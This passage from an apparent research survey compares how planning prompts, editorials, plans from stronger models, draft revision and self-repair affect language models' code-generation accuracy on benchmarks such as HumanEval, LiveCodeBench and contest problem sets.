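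The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) classifies prompts built on code structure separately from plan prompts. It lists later extensions of the structure-based prompts that break a problem into modules or cover a dozen programming languages.

### Deciding when to plan

*Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) retests both methods on three newer models. Its pass@1 results, again in percent, look very different from those of 2023.

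| Model and test set | Direct, no examples | Examples of problems with code | Self-planning | Structured chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, HumanEval | 75.5 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, MBPP | 61.4 | 68.7 | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval | 46.0 | 72.7 | 58.9 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, MBPP | 46.1 | 73.4 | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval | 85.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 | 91.0 |
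| DeepSeek-V3, MBPP | 89.0 | 89.2 | 80.5 | 79.3 |

Self-planning never did better than plain examples, and structured chain-of-thought beat them in one of six comparisons. The results did not repeat the earlier pattern by difficulty either. On the HumanEval problems that a classifier labelled complex, DeepSeek-V3 solved 83.1% directly and 75.3% with self-planning. On those labelled simple, it solved 90.9% both ways.

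Li, Huang and colleagues kept the old limit of 300 tokens for the plan and another 300 for the program. This may have put planning at a disadvantage, since a newer model that writes at greater length could be cut off. The baseline may also have been distorted. Three examples raised DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval by 27 points, which suggests that without them the model often failed to produce its answer in the expected form. Its gains over the bare prompt are therefore probably due more to the weakness of that prompt than to planning.

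Their remedy is to plan only when a problem seems to need it. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reads the problem statement, labels it "Simple" or "Complex" and gives a reason. It does this before any code is written, so it can't use a failed attempt to judge difficulty. For a simple problem, the coding model sees three worked examples and writes the program. For a complex one, it first writes what Li, Huang and colleagues call an intention chain-of-thought. This consists of a specification, which defines the input and output, and an idea, which gives the core of the algorithm and estimates its running time. For the voucher problem, the idea might be "count earlier prices in a hash table, in time proportional to n". Estimating the running time, which neither of the 2023 formats asks the model to do, could reveal that checking every pair is slow.

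The classifier's standard for "complex" is low. It labelled a function that removes vowels as simple, but one that checks whether a list only rises or only falls as complex, because there are two directions to check. It labelled 53 of the 164 problems in HumanEval as simple, along with 275 of 427 in MBPP and 64 of 178 in OpenEval, a set of contest-style problems. For McEval, a set of 50 Python functions, the system used the benchmark's own difficulty labels.

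These labels make it possible to test the claim that planning is wasted on simple problems. Li, Huang and colleagues tried four older prompts that ask for text before code: self-planning, structured chain-of-thought, and two versions of step-by-step reasoning. They tested each prompt with three models on four test sets, which gives 48 comparisons on simple problems. The claim mostly held when direct generation also got worked examples, since the older prompts then scored lower in 37 comparisons. They scored below direct generation without examples in only 13. On complex problems, they still scored below direct generation with examples in 27 of 48 comparisons, so the case for using them there is not strong.

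Intention prompts did better. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with intention prompts on every problem, only on complex problems, and on no problems.

| Test set | Plain examples always | Intention prompt always | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 84.8 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| MBPP | 89.2 | 80.7 | 90.2 |
| OpenEval | 42.8 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| McEval | 51.6 | 67.2 | 65.2 |

Routing comes close to the better fixed choice on each set or slightly beats it. This is useful because a user with a new set of problems doesn't know which fixed choice is better. Routing also saves computation. For DeepSeek-V3, it used 19% fewer tokens on HumanEval and 53% fewer on MBPP than using intention prompts for every problem.

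Where the border between simple and complex falls seems to matter little. When GPT-4o replaced Qwen3-8B as the classifier, it labeled 363 of the 427 MBPP problems simple, and its labels differed from Qwen3-8B's on almost a quarter of them. DeepSeek-Coder's final score only changed from 72.3% to 72.8%. On recent contest problems, though, the advantage is small. On LiveCodeBench, where the system took its difficulty labels from the dataset, planning every problem with intention prompts scored highest at 45.1%, followed by routing at 44.5%, structured chain-of-thought at 43.4%, plain examples at 42.6%, and self-planning at 37.2%.

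### Self-written plans in 2026

The broadest recent test is *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They had 13 models plan and write code for 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025 and 217 Python functions from Code2Bench, which draws its tasks from code committed between May and September 2025. They turned off thinking mode in the models that have one. Each model wrote three plans per problem and one program from each plan, and the score is the average over the three. The table shows how many points each family of models gained or lost when it wrote its own plan instead of coding directly.

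| Models | LiveCodeBench | Code2Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (four sizes) | +0.4 to +4.2 | −2.3 to +2.2 |
| Gemma-3 (three sizes) | −2.7 to −0.6 | −3.8 to −3.1 |
| Ministral-3 (three sizes) | −4.0 to −3.1 | −6.5 to −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash | −8.6 to −3.0 | −0.9 to −0.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +1.2 | +4.3 |

Self-written plans helped 5 of the 13 models on LiveCodeBench and 4 on Code2Bench, but lowered scores by an average of about 1.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. Many of these differences amount to only a few problems, since one LiveCodeBench problem is worth 0.6 points. But every Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek model lost points on both sets, and all the gains came from Qwen3 models and GPT-5.6-Sol. Size does not predict which models benefit, although it seemed to in 2023, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far larger than any of the Qwen3 models.

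The planning prompt may explain some of the losses. It asks for a short numbered plan and forbids deliberation, uncertainty, self-correction and discarded approaches. A model that follows it has to commit to one method immediately, much as it would if it started by writing the code. In direct generation, the model could work through the problem before writing the program, because its reply could be up to 8,192 tokens long and the software took only the last block of code.

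Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that models asked for a direct answer often reason first if they have room to. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They then tested models on mathematics, logic and language questions. To force a direct answer, they wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, scored 16.0 points higher with chain-of-thought than with these forced answers. Chain-of-thought gained it only 2.7 points over ordinary requests for the final answer, because it had written long answers to 79% of those requests.

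If the same thing happens with code, many newer models already do some planning when a tester asks only for the program. A separate plan would then add little, and the measured gain would understate how much the model's intermediate work contributes. That would fit the decline since 2023, but Ariel and colleagues did not test programming, and none of these studies ran the forced comparison on contest problems.

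A broad study from the end of 2025 is more favourable to planning. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, tested six models with 7 to 480 billion parameters and found that structured methods improved pass@1 by 5% to 12% on average over direct generation. Asking a model to think step by step, with no examples, sometimes lowered its score. Results depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning and were best when strong models wrote structured plans. The average gain therefore doesn't contradict the losses among models that wrote their own plans.

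### Why a self-written plan can help at all

It is not obvious that a self-written plan should ever help, since the same model writes both the plan and the code after reading the same problem. Jin and colleagues approach this question with a quantity from information theory, which makes it possible to state the puzzle precisely.

Let X be the problem statement, C the plan and Y a correct program. The entropy H(Y | X) measures how uncertain Y remains to someone who has read X. The conditional mutual information is the amount by which reading the plan as well reduces that uncertainty:

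I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

A self-written plan C depends only on the problem statement X, the model's weights and the random numbers used to pick tokens. The coder already has the statement and the weights, and the random numbers are unrelated to the answer Y. So for a coder that makes full use of what it has, P(Y | X, C) = P(Y | X). The entropies H(Y | X, C) and H(Y | X) are then equal, so I(Y; C | X) = 0 and the plan gives the coder no new information about the answer.

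This argument is theoretical and depends on several assumptions. The planner must not see anything that the coder doesn't. Self-planning violates this slightly, because the worked examples appear in the planning prompt but not in the coding prompt, and a plan made from the reference code violates it completely. Y must also be a correct program, fixed by the problem. If Y were the program the model goes on to write, the quantity would usually be positive, because the code tends to follow the plan even when the plan is wrong. Finally, the argument assumes a coder that draws every conclusion its knowledge allows. Real models don't, which is why a plan can still help.

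Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to describe this gap. Standard information theory has a rule, the data processing inequality, by which no computation on X can increase its information about Y. Their counterexample in practice is an encrypted message. In principle, the encrypted text and the plain text contain the same information, because unlimited computing power could decrypt the message. For any real reader, the plain text is far more useful. They therefore define uncertainty relative to a set V of predictors that the reader can actually use:

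H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can achieve

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor gives to the right answer y after reading x. Under this definition, processing can create usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and so can working out a plan when the coder cannot go from statement to program in one step. In the voucher problem, the plan "count earlier prices equal to t − x" follows from the statement, but a model that reads the plan has much less left to do.

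A plan can make the task easier by adding computation or by dividing one hard step into easier ones. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its network, so even a short plan adds some computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, 2024) showed that the content of the extra tokens need not matter. They trained language models to solve two hard algorithmic tasks with a row of meaningless dots in place of reasoning, while the same kind of model failed without any tokens between the question and the answer. But the models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training. An ordinary model probably gains little from length alone, and padding a prompt with full stops had no effect in the prompt-repetition experiments.

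Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain why smaller steps can be easier. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Articles about France name its capital, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few texts put France and that climate together. A model can answer more reliably if it first writes "Paris", because its training data covers each of the two links well. In symbols, where A is the country, B the capital and C the climate:

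P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B

They prove this for a simple case in which the variables form a chain, each depending on the one before. The model trains only on pairs of neighbours, with a penalty that pulls its estimates towards uniform guesses. For two variables that never appeared together, the direct estimate is just a uniform guess. Estimating through the variables in between gives a mixture of the true probability and the uniform guess, which is closer to the truth. They also trained language models from scratch on artificial data with 100 variables. Intermediate steps helped only when the training samples contained variables that were close together in the network.

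The same reasoning may apply to programming. A model's training data may contain few stories about shop vouchers next to programs that solve them, but many explanations that connect "count the pairs with a given sum" to a hash table, and many programs that use one. A plan can connect the story to the program through these intermediate steps. If so, planning should help least when the training data already connects the problem to its solution, as it may for short, common functions like those in HumanEval and MBPP. That fits the weak results of planning with newer models on those sets, but Prystawski and colleagues did not study code, and their proof assumes that the model uses the right intermediate variables, which a wrong plan does not supply.

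A stronger model's plan is different because it depends on weights that the coder doesn't have. It can name an algorithm that the coder would never have found, so it adds information beyond the problem statement and the coder's own weights. This information is new to the coder only because its computing power is limited, since a contest statement already determines which programs are correct. With plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3-4B rose from 24.6% to 50.1% on LiveCodeBench in tests by Wang and colleagues. But more information does not guarantee a better program. In *Review Beats Planning* (2026), a separate reasoning model's plans introduced errors in 15 of 164 problems, and the coder did worse with the plans than alone.

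## Self-written plans compared with correct plans

A program written from a plan can fail because the plan was wrong or because the model implemented a good plan badly. To separate the two causes, researchers can give the model a plan from someone who knows the solution and measure how much its score rises.

### Own editorials and gold editorials

Contest organisers often publish an editorial for each problem, which explains the intended solution in words. Hadhoud and colleagues collected 83 problems that came with a "gold" editorial by the problem's setter or tester. They had 19 models write code from the problem alone, from the problem and the model's own editorial, and from the problem and the gold editorial.

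The problems come from three midterm contests in a programming course at the National University of Singapore and four regional rounds of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams. None of these contests is hosted on a big site such as Codeforces, so models are less likely to have seen the problems in training. Every program was in C++ and had to pass the contest's full set of tests.

For a self-written editorial, the researchers told the model to restate the problem, explain the approach step by step, respect the time and memory limits, and argue that the solution is correct. The editorial could include a little pseudocode but no real code. In the coding prompt, they then told the model to follow the editorial "exactly", no matter who had written it.

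They also ranked the problems in each contest by the share of human teams that had solved them, and split the ranking into thirds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the 19 models.

| Problems | Direct | Own editorial | Gold editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 83 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 |
| Easiest third (26) | 41.3 | 43.1 | 59.9 |
| Middle third (28) | 22.2 | 21.6 | 39.1 |
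| Hardest third (29) | 8.0 | 6.5 | 16.5 |

On average, a self-written editorial made no difference. Eight models scored higher with one, ten scored lower and one scored the same. Twelve of the 19 models scored within three problems of their direct score, a difference that could easily be luck with one attempt per problem. Without DeepSeek-R1, which gained a lot, the average would be a loss of about one point.

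The gold editorial raised every model's score, by between 3.6 points (Llama-3.3-70B) and 31.3 points (Claude Sonnet 4, from 16.9% to 48.2%). The coding prompt was the same for both kinds of editorial, so the 14.6-point gap between them comes from the editorials' content.

Even so, the models failed 62% of the time when given a correct editorial, and 83.5% of the time on the hardest third of the problems. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, failed 14 of the 83 problems. Hadhoud and colleagues call this the implementation gap. Some of it may come from the gold editorials, which assume the reader knows the standard techniques. Models write longer editorials that spell out more steps, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher with its own (45.8%) than with the gold ones (43.4%). The gold score is therefore only an approximate upper limit on how well models can do with a correct plan.

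In 2023, Li, Tworkowski and colleagues tested how detailed a correct plan has to be in *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs*. They gave GPT-3.5 a problem and a correct human program, and asked it to explain the program at several levels of detail. GPT-3.5 then tried to solve the problem again, seeing only the problem statement and one part of the explanation. The table gives the percentage of the 165 CodeContests test problems it solved.

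| What GPT-3.5 saw | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| The problem, with a prompt to reason step by step | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| The name of the algorithm | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| The running time of the solution | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| The solution in one sentence | 4.2 | 13.9 |
| A short explanation of the solution | 6.1 | 23.6 |
| A step-by-step description | 13.3 | 42.4 |

Naming the algorithm did not help. The step-by-step description helped a great deal, but it restates a working program in words, so the model had little left to work out. The ten-attempt scores are also higher because each attempt used an explanation of a different human program. With one-sentence hints, the model solved 13.9% of the problems when each of the ten attempts used a different hint, but 6.7% when all ten used the same one.

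The detailed hints mostly prevented slow programs. Among the programs that passed the public samples, the judge rejected 48.9% for running too long when GPT-3.5 was given only the problem, and 11.4% when it was given a step-by-step description.

### Where self-written plans go wrong

Hadhoud and colleagues asked an expert to read 22 of the models' own editorials and find out what was wrong with them. The expert was an International Olympiad in Informatics medalist who had competed in the ICPC World Finals. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had each written one editorial for each of the 11 problems in a 2025 midterm contest, and the expert did not know which model had written which.

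The expert judged 15 of the editorials correct, and 12 of these led to accepted programs. Of the other three, two led to programs that ran too long and one to a program that crashed. The remaining seven editorials were incorrect, and none led to an accepted program. Five of them described an algorithm that does not solve the problem, and two described one that gives right answers too slowly.

One of the wrong algorithms was for a problem called "Arts and Computing Students". Students sit in a row of seats divided into pairs, and every computing student (C) must end up sharing a pair with an arts student (A). A student may move only into an empty seat directly beside them, so nobody can pass anybody else. DeepSeek-R1's editorial incorrectly allowed students to move anywhere.

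The order of the students is fixed, and this changes the answer to the second sample in the problem statement. The row is AAA.CCAC, where the dot is an empty seat. If students could move anywhere, they could sit as AC, AC, AC and A with an empty seat, and the answer would be yes. In the fixed order, the two Cs in the middle need the As on either side of them, which leaves the last C without a partner, so the correct answer is no.

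GPT-5 also got this problem wrong. The algorithm in its editorial paired neighbours greedily from left to right, which can use more pairs of seats than necessary. According to the gold editorial, many teams made a similar mistake and started coding a wrong greedy solution right away.

DeepSeek-R1's plan for "Ficketts Conjecture for Polyominoes" has the other kind of fault. The problem involves counting border squares where one copy of a polyomino, a shape made of equal squares, overlaps another. The plan was to try every rotation and position and scan the whole grid each time. The gold editorial points out that the number of border squares in a convex shape is at most proportional to the number of rows plus the number of columns, so a program can list them in advance and check only those. On a 1,000 by 1,000 board, that would mean a few thousand checks per position instead of a million.

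Evidence from one expert and one contest is limited, so Hadhoud and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro label the editorials of all 19 models, using the gold editorial as a reference. Gemini agreed with the expert on whether an editorial was correct in 18 of 22 cases. For every model, code was significantly more likely to pass when Gemini had judged the editorial correct. For most models, the most common fault was a wrong algorithm, though Claude models more often had a sound approach that was too slow.

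Choosing the right family of techniques is weak evidence that a plan is correct. GPT-5's editorial for "Dependency Flood" used the same technique as the gold editorial, but it added up values only from the root of a tree downwards, although the solution also needs them added upwards. This fits the 2023 finding that naming the algorithm as a hint does not help.

### When planning pays

The expert's counts make it possible to work out when a plan is worth writing. The plans a model might write can be divided into right and wrong ones, with

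- q, the chance that the plan is right
- a, the chance that the code passes after a right plan
- b, the chance that the code passes after a wrong plan
- d, the chance that directly generated code passes

The model succeeds either through a right plan, with probability q·a, or in spite of a wrong one, with probability (1 − q)·b. Planning therefore pays when

q·a + (1 − q)·b > d

In the expert's sample, q = 15/22, a = 12/15 and b = 0. The left side is 15/22 × 12/15 = 12/22, so planning helps if direct generation solves fewer than about 54.5% of the problems.

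This pools two very different models. GPT-5 wrote correct plans for nine of the 11 problems, and eight of those plans led to accepted code, so the left side of the condition is 8/11, or 73%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote six correct plans, and four led to accepted code, which gives 4/11, or 36%. Their direct scores on all 83 problems were 67.5% and 28.9%, so the condition suggests that both should gain from planning, and both did. This is only a rough check, because 11 problems is a small sample and the direct scores come from the larger set.

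The condition can also be written as

q·(a − d) > (1 − q)·(d − b)

The left side is the gain from correct plans, and the right side is the loss from wrong ones. If a is no higher than d, planning can't improve results, however good the plans are. This is probably the case on easy test sets, where strong models already solve nearly everything directly.

As direct generation improves, plans have to be right more often. With a = 0.8 and b = 0, a model that solves 30% of problems directly needs a right plan 37.5% of the time, while one that solves 60% directly needs one 75% of the time. This may partly explain why planning prompts helped the models of 2023 more than they help current ones.

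The expert's estimates of a and b are both uncertain. Seven failures out of seven are compatible with a true b as high as about 0.35, and in the larger set that Gemini labelled, a few programs passed after plans it judged wrong. The estimate of 0.8 for a is probably too high for contest problems in general, because it covers only problems for which the models found the right plan, which tend to be easier. When given gold editorials for all 83 problems, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% on average.

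The average direct score also doesn't show how well a model does without a plan on the problems where its plan would be wrong, and the loss from wrong plans depends on this. Suppose a model plans wrongly on 30 problems out of 100. If direct generation would have failed on all 30 anyway, the wrong plans do no harm. If it would have solved 10 of them, the model loses those 10 solutions by planning.

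*PaT* (2026) describes a method that limits this loss by planning only after direct generation has failed. A model first writes several programs, and the system tests them and returns one that passes. If they all fail, a planner splits the problem into smaller ones, which the system tries to solve in the same way. At that point the direct score on the problem is probably close to zero, so even an unreliable planner can do little further harm. The method needs tests good enough to identify a correct program.

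Planning can still clearly help when direct scores are low. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) report a 15.31% improvement when their system moved from direct generation to a planning phase. Letting the model revise its plan twice, without running any code, raised pass@1 further, to 48.65%. Direct generation must therefore have solved at most about 42% of the problems, which leaves room for imperfect plans to help.

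### Plans from a different model

Gold editorials exist only for problems that somebody has already solved. For a new problem, the closest substitute is a plan written by a stronger model. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models mostly scored lower when they used their own plans. The researchers also had one model implement another's plans.

The planning prompt forbids deliberation, code and pseudocode. The plan must preserve the required behaviour and edge cases, and describe the data structures, control flow and main operations in the order the program will carry them out. Thinking mode was off for both planning and coding. For each problem, every coder received the same three plans from a given planner, with no selection of the better ones.

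The table shows the percentage of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems that each coder solved.

| Coder | Direct | Own plans | Plans by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.6 | 29.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3 | 27.6 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 17.1 | 26.1 |

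DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 8.6 points with its own plans and gained 7.8 with plans by GPT-5.6-Sol. It also implemented those plans better than GPT-5.6-Sol did. Gemma-3-4B gained much less than the larger models, probably because it codes too poorly to carry out the plans. The gains were smaller on Code2Bench, where the tasks are single functions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, went from 36.4% to 40.3%.

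Plans help less as the planner's advantage over the coder shrinks, and they can make results worse. Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems directly, and its score with other models' plans ranged from well below that to well above it.

| Planner | Planner's own direct score | Qwen3.8-27B with its plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.9 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 59.4 |
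| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 71.1 |

Plans from the two models that were weaker than Qwen3.8-27B at writing code directly lowered its score. But a model's direct score doesn't perfectly predict how good its plans are. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol score almost the same when they write code directly, yet Qwen3.8-27B scored 11.6 points higher with plans from GPT-5.6-Sol than with plans from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

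Wang and colleagues found a LiveCodeBench problem on which one model planned better and the other implemented better. The problem involves the smallest and largest elements of all the short subsequences of a list. Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B both failed it when they wrote code without planning first. Qwen3-8B then wrote a good plan, which was to sort the list and count the subsequences in which each element is the smallest or the largest, but implemented it incorrectly. Ministral-3-8B wrote a poor plan but produced a correct program from Qwen3-8B's plan.

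Hadhoud and colleagues also gave three open-weight coding models editorials written by five stronger models. Each coding model did at least as well with any of these editorials as with its own. Some pairings did better than the same coding model with gold editorials, perhaps because models explain more of the steps.

Who wrote the plan also matters when interpreting the December 2025 study by Jin and colleagues, which compares five prompting styles. One style is called "Self-Planning", but GPT-5-Mini wrote the plans, and the six models under test wrote only the code. The table gives average pass@1 over the six models and six sets of Python problems, most of which ask for a single function.

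| Style | Who writes the preliminary text | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | nobody | 54.10 |
| "Let's think step by step" | the coder itself | 52.03 |
| Self-Planning | GPT-5-Mini | 57.60 |
| Structured chain-of-thought | GPT-5-Mini | 56.65 |
| Long reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.86 |

Step-by-step thinking was the only style in which the coder wrote its own preliminary text, and the only one that did worse than direct generation. The published averages for these two methods appear to be swapped for two of the models. Recalculating the averages from the scores on each problem set gives 53.8% for direct generation and 52.0% for step-by-step thinking, so direct generation still did better.

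That difference is weak evidence that thinking step by step is harmful in general. Almost half of it comes from one problem set, BigCodeBench, where two Qwen3 models both fell from 31.76% to 14.19%. A drop that large and identical could come from a formatting failure rather than bad reasoning. GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model gained slightly from thinking step by step.

Plans written by GPT-5-Mini helped mainly on harder problems. On MHPP, a set of 210 handwritten Python problems harder than those in HumanEval, the plans raised the average from 39.0% to 56.9%. On the easy MBPP set, the average fell from 56.6% to 55.4%.

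Jin and colleagues also tested whether a bad plan does harm. They compared plans written in the same structured template by GPT-5-Mini and by a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for planning. Across programming problems in 12 languages, about 72% were solved without a plan, 69% with the small model's plans, and 77% with GPT-5-Mini's plans. GPT-5 did worse with either set of plans than with none, as one would expect when both planners are weaker than the coder.

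### Commitment to a wrong plan

The leading explanation for these losses is that a wrong plan commits the model to a wrong program. Hadhoud and colleagues use it to explain why some models do worse with their own editorials. A model given a plan assigns high probability to code that implements it. Without the plan, the model might have chosen a different algorithm, or run into a difficulty partway through its answer and changed course. When the prompt instructs the model to follow the plan exactly, a model that could have solved the voucher problem with a hash table may instead write the two nested loops in its plan.

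This lowers a score only if the model plans wrongly on problems that it would otherwise have solved and then follows the plan instead of correcting it. The expert's seven wrong editorials and seven failed programs are consistent with the second condition, but they can't establish the first. A hard problem makes both a wrong plan and a wrong program more likely, so the two would tend to occur together even if the plan had no influence on the code.

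A 2024 experiment suggests that models can have access to a better approach than the one they choose. Shi and colleagues picked 15 olympiad problems that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had solved with any automatic method the researchers tried. A person who knew the solutions then gave the models feedback on their attempts. This person could make general comments, such as that the algorithm was wrong or that an index might go out of bounds, but could not supply a specific fix. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none.

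Sometimes ruling out GPT-4's first approach was enough. It found the right strategy for "Hungry Cow" after being told not to use a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest or largest item. For "Photoshoot", the person gave a stronger hint by asking whether the number of steps could be calculated directly from the cows' existing order, and GPT-4 switched from simulating the process to counting.

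The result fits the idea of commitment, since the same model could write a correct program after dropping its first plan. But the person knew the answers, and even "wrong algorithm" is information that a model working alone doesn't have. Thirteen of the 15 problems also came from the easiest of the olympiad's four levels. GPT-3.5 tended to make unrelated changes when given the same kind of help, so dropping a plan helps only a model that can find a better one.

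The experiments that swap planners are better evidence, because they change the plan and hold the coder, the problems and the prompt constant. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 16.4 points higher with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans than with its own, so the presence of a plan in the prompt cannot explain why it did badly with its own. When weaker models' plans pushed Qwen3.8-27B below its direct score, those plans must have made it fail some problems that it could solve alone. Plans introduced the same kind of error in *Review Beats Planning*.

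These experiments show that poor plans cause failures, but not which flaws in the plans cause them. A weaker planner may choose the wrong algorithm more often, and its plans may also be vaguer or leave out edge cases. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, the small model's plans averaged 150 tokens and GPT-5-Mini's averaged 380, so the plans differed in length as well as quality.

A cleaner test would introduce a single error into a correct plan and change nothing else. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to do this, as part of a method for training planners. A model changes a small part of a passage of correct reasoning to insert a specified fault, such as a wrong algorithm, a missing edge case, an off-by-one index or an approach that ignores input size. Comparing code written from the original plan, the altered plan and no plan would show how much harm each fault does. If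 a wrong algorithm pulled the score far below direct generation while a missing edge case hardly mattered, that would be strong evidence for commitment.

Wang and colleagues' planning prompt bans deliberation, which may make wrong plans more common. If it does, commitment to the plan would explain why the coder doesn't recover from them. The planning prompts in *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) leave more room for checking. They ask the model to justify its algorithm against the constraints and list the edge cases, which could reveal that 2 × 10^10 checks will take longer than two seconds.

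The coding prompt could matter just as much. Hadhoud and colleagues told their models to follow the editorial exactly, whereas the 2023 structured chain-of-thought prompt included a warning that the plan might contain errors and an instruction to check it. Such a warning should help most when the plan is wrong, but it could also lead a model to abandon a correct plan. Testing the same plans with both instructions would show how much of the harm comes from the plan and how much from the instruction to follow it exactly.

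## Draft programs and several plans per problem

When a model follows a wrong plan, nothing reveals the mistake until the program is finished. Running a draft program and comparing its output with the sample outputs can reveal it earlier. A tester can also ask for several plans and a program from each, so that if one plan is wrong, another program may still be correct.

### One draft, then a final answer

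In the simplest scheme, the model writes a draft c1 from the problem x, then reads both and writes its final program c2:

c1 ~ M(c | x), then c2 ~ M(c | x, c1)

A draft gives the model something exact to check. A plan for the voucher problem can leave open whether the program records a price before or after the look-up, but a draft has to do one or the other. A model that traces the faulty draft through the sample list 1, 5, 3, 3, 5 will find that the third look-up gives 1 instead of 0, because the draft pairs the first 3-coin item with itself.

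The model may also copy the mistake, since the lines it found probable the first time are probably no less so once they appear in the prompt. Or it may "correct" a program that was already right. Let d be the share of drafts that are correct, f the chance that a revision fixes a wrong draft, and h the chance that it breaks a correct one. Revision raises the score when

(1 − d)·f > d·h

If 60% of drafts are correct and revision breaks one in ten of those, revision has to fix more than 15% of the incorrect drafts to raise overall accuracy.

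Some evidence suggests that models break correct programs when they keep writing. In the HumanEval experiments of *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), models produced 85% to 88% of their reasoning tokens after settling on an answer. The extra text sometimes replaced a correct solution with a buggy one, and correcting for this raised a 32-billion-parameter thinking model's score from 64.6% to 78.2%. This evidence is indirect because the models were reasoning continuously, not answering a separate request to revise a draft.

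Running the drafts on tests lets the model revise only those that fail, so h falls to nearly zero. The error messages may also raise f.

### Repair after a failed test

In self-repair, a model fixes its own program after seeing it fail a test. A fair test compares this with writing a new program from scratch, since both use up an attempt. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama on HumanEval and 300 APPS problems. The model wrote several drafts, and the system ran them on the tests. For each failure, the model received the error message or a failing input, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repair.

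The gains were small and depended on how the attempts were divided between drafts and repairs. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each (up to 20 programs) solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each (up to 22 programs) solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs. Writing more drafts makes it more likely that one is close to correct, and repeated repairs of a very wrong draft are mostly wasted. With GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, repair roughly matched or did worse than fresh sampling on APPS, though with GPT-3.5 it solved up to 34% more competition-level problems.

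Diagnosis is the weak step. The faulty voucher draft prints 5 where the sample output is 3, but the mismatch does not reveal the cause. A model could subtract 2 at the end, pass the sample and fail nearly every hidden test. To measure how much diagnosis matters, Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4 then wrote repairs from the programmers' explanations and from its own. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with human explanations and 33.3% with GPT-4's. On competition-level problems, the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers, and GPT-4 never expressed doubt.

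*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with newer models on CodeContests. Each model could write three programs, and the system used the sample test results to choose one to submit. The reasoning prompts ask for text before the code, such as a solution in ordinary language. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

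| Model | Three fresh programs | Three fresh, with reasoning prompts | One draft and up to two repairs | Draft and repairs, with reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 40.1 |

Plain repair lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.5 points and raised the two Llama models' scores by about 2 points each. All three models did best when repair was combined with reasoning prompts, likely because a model given only its draft and an error message tends to patch the draft, while a prompt to rethink the problem gives it a chance to change the algorithm.

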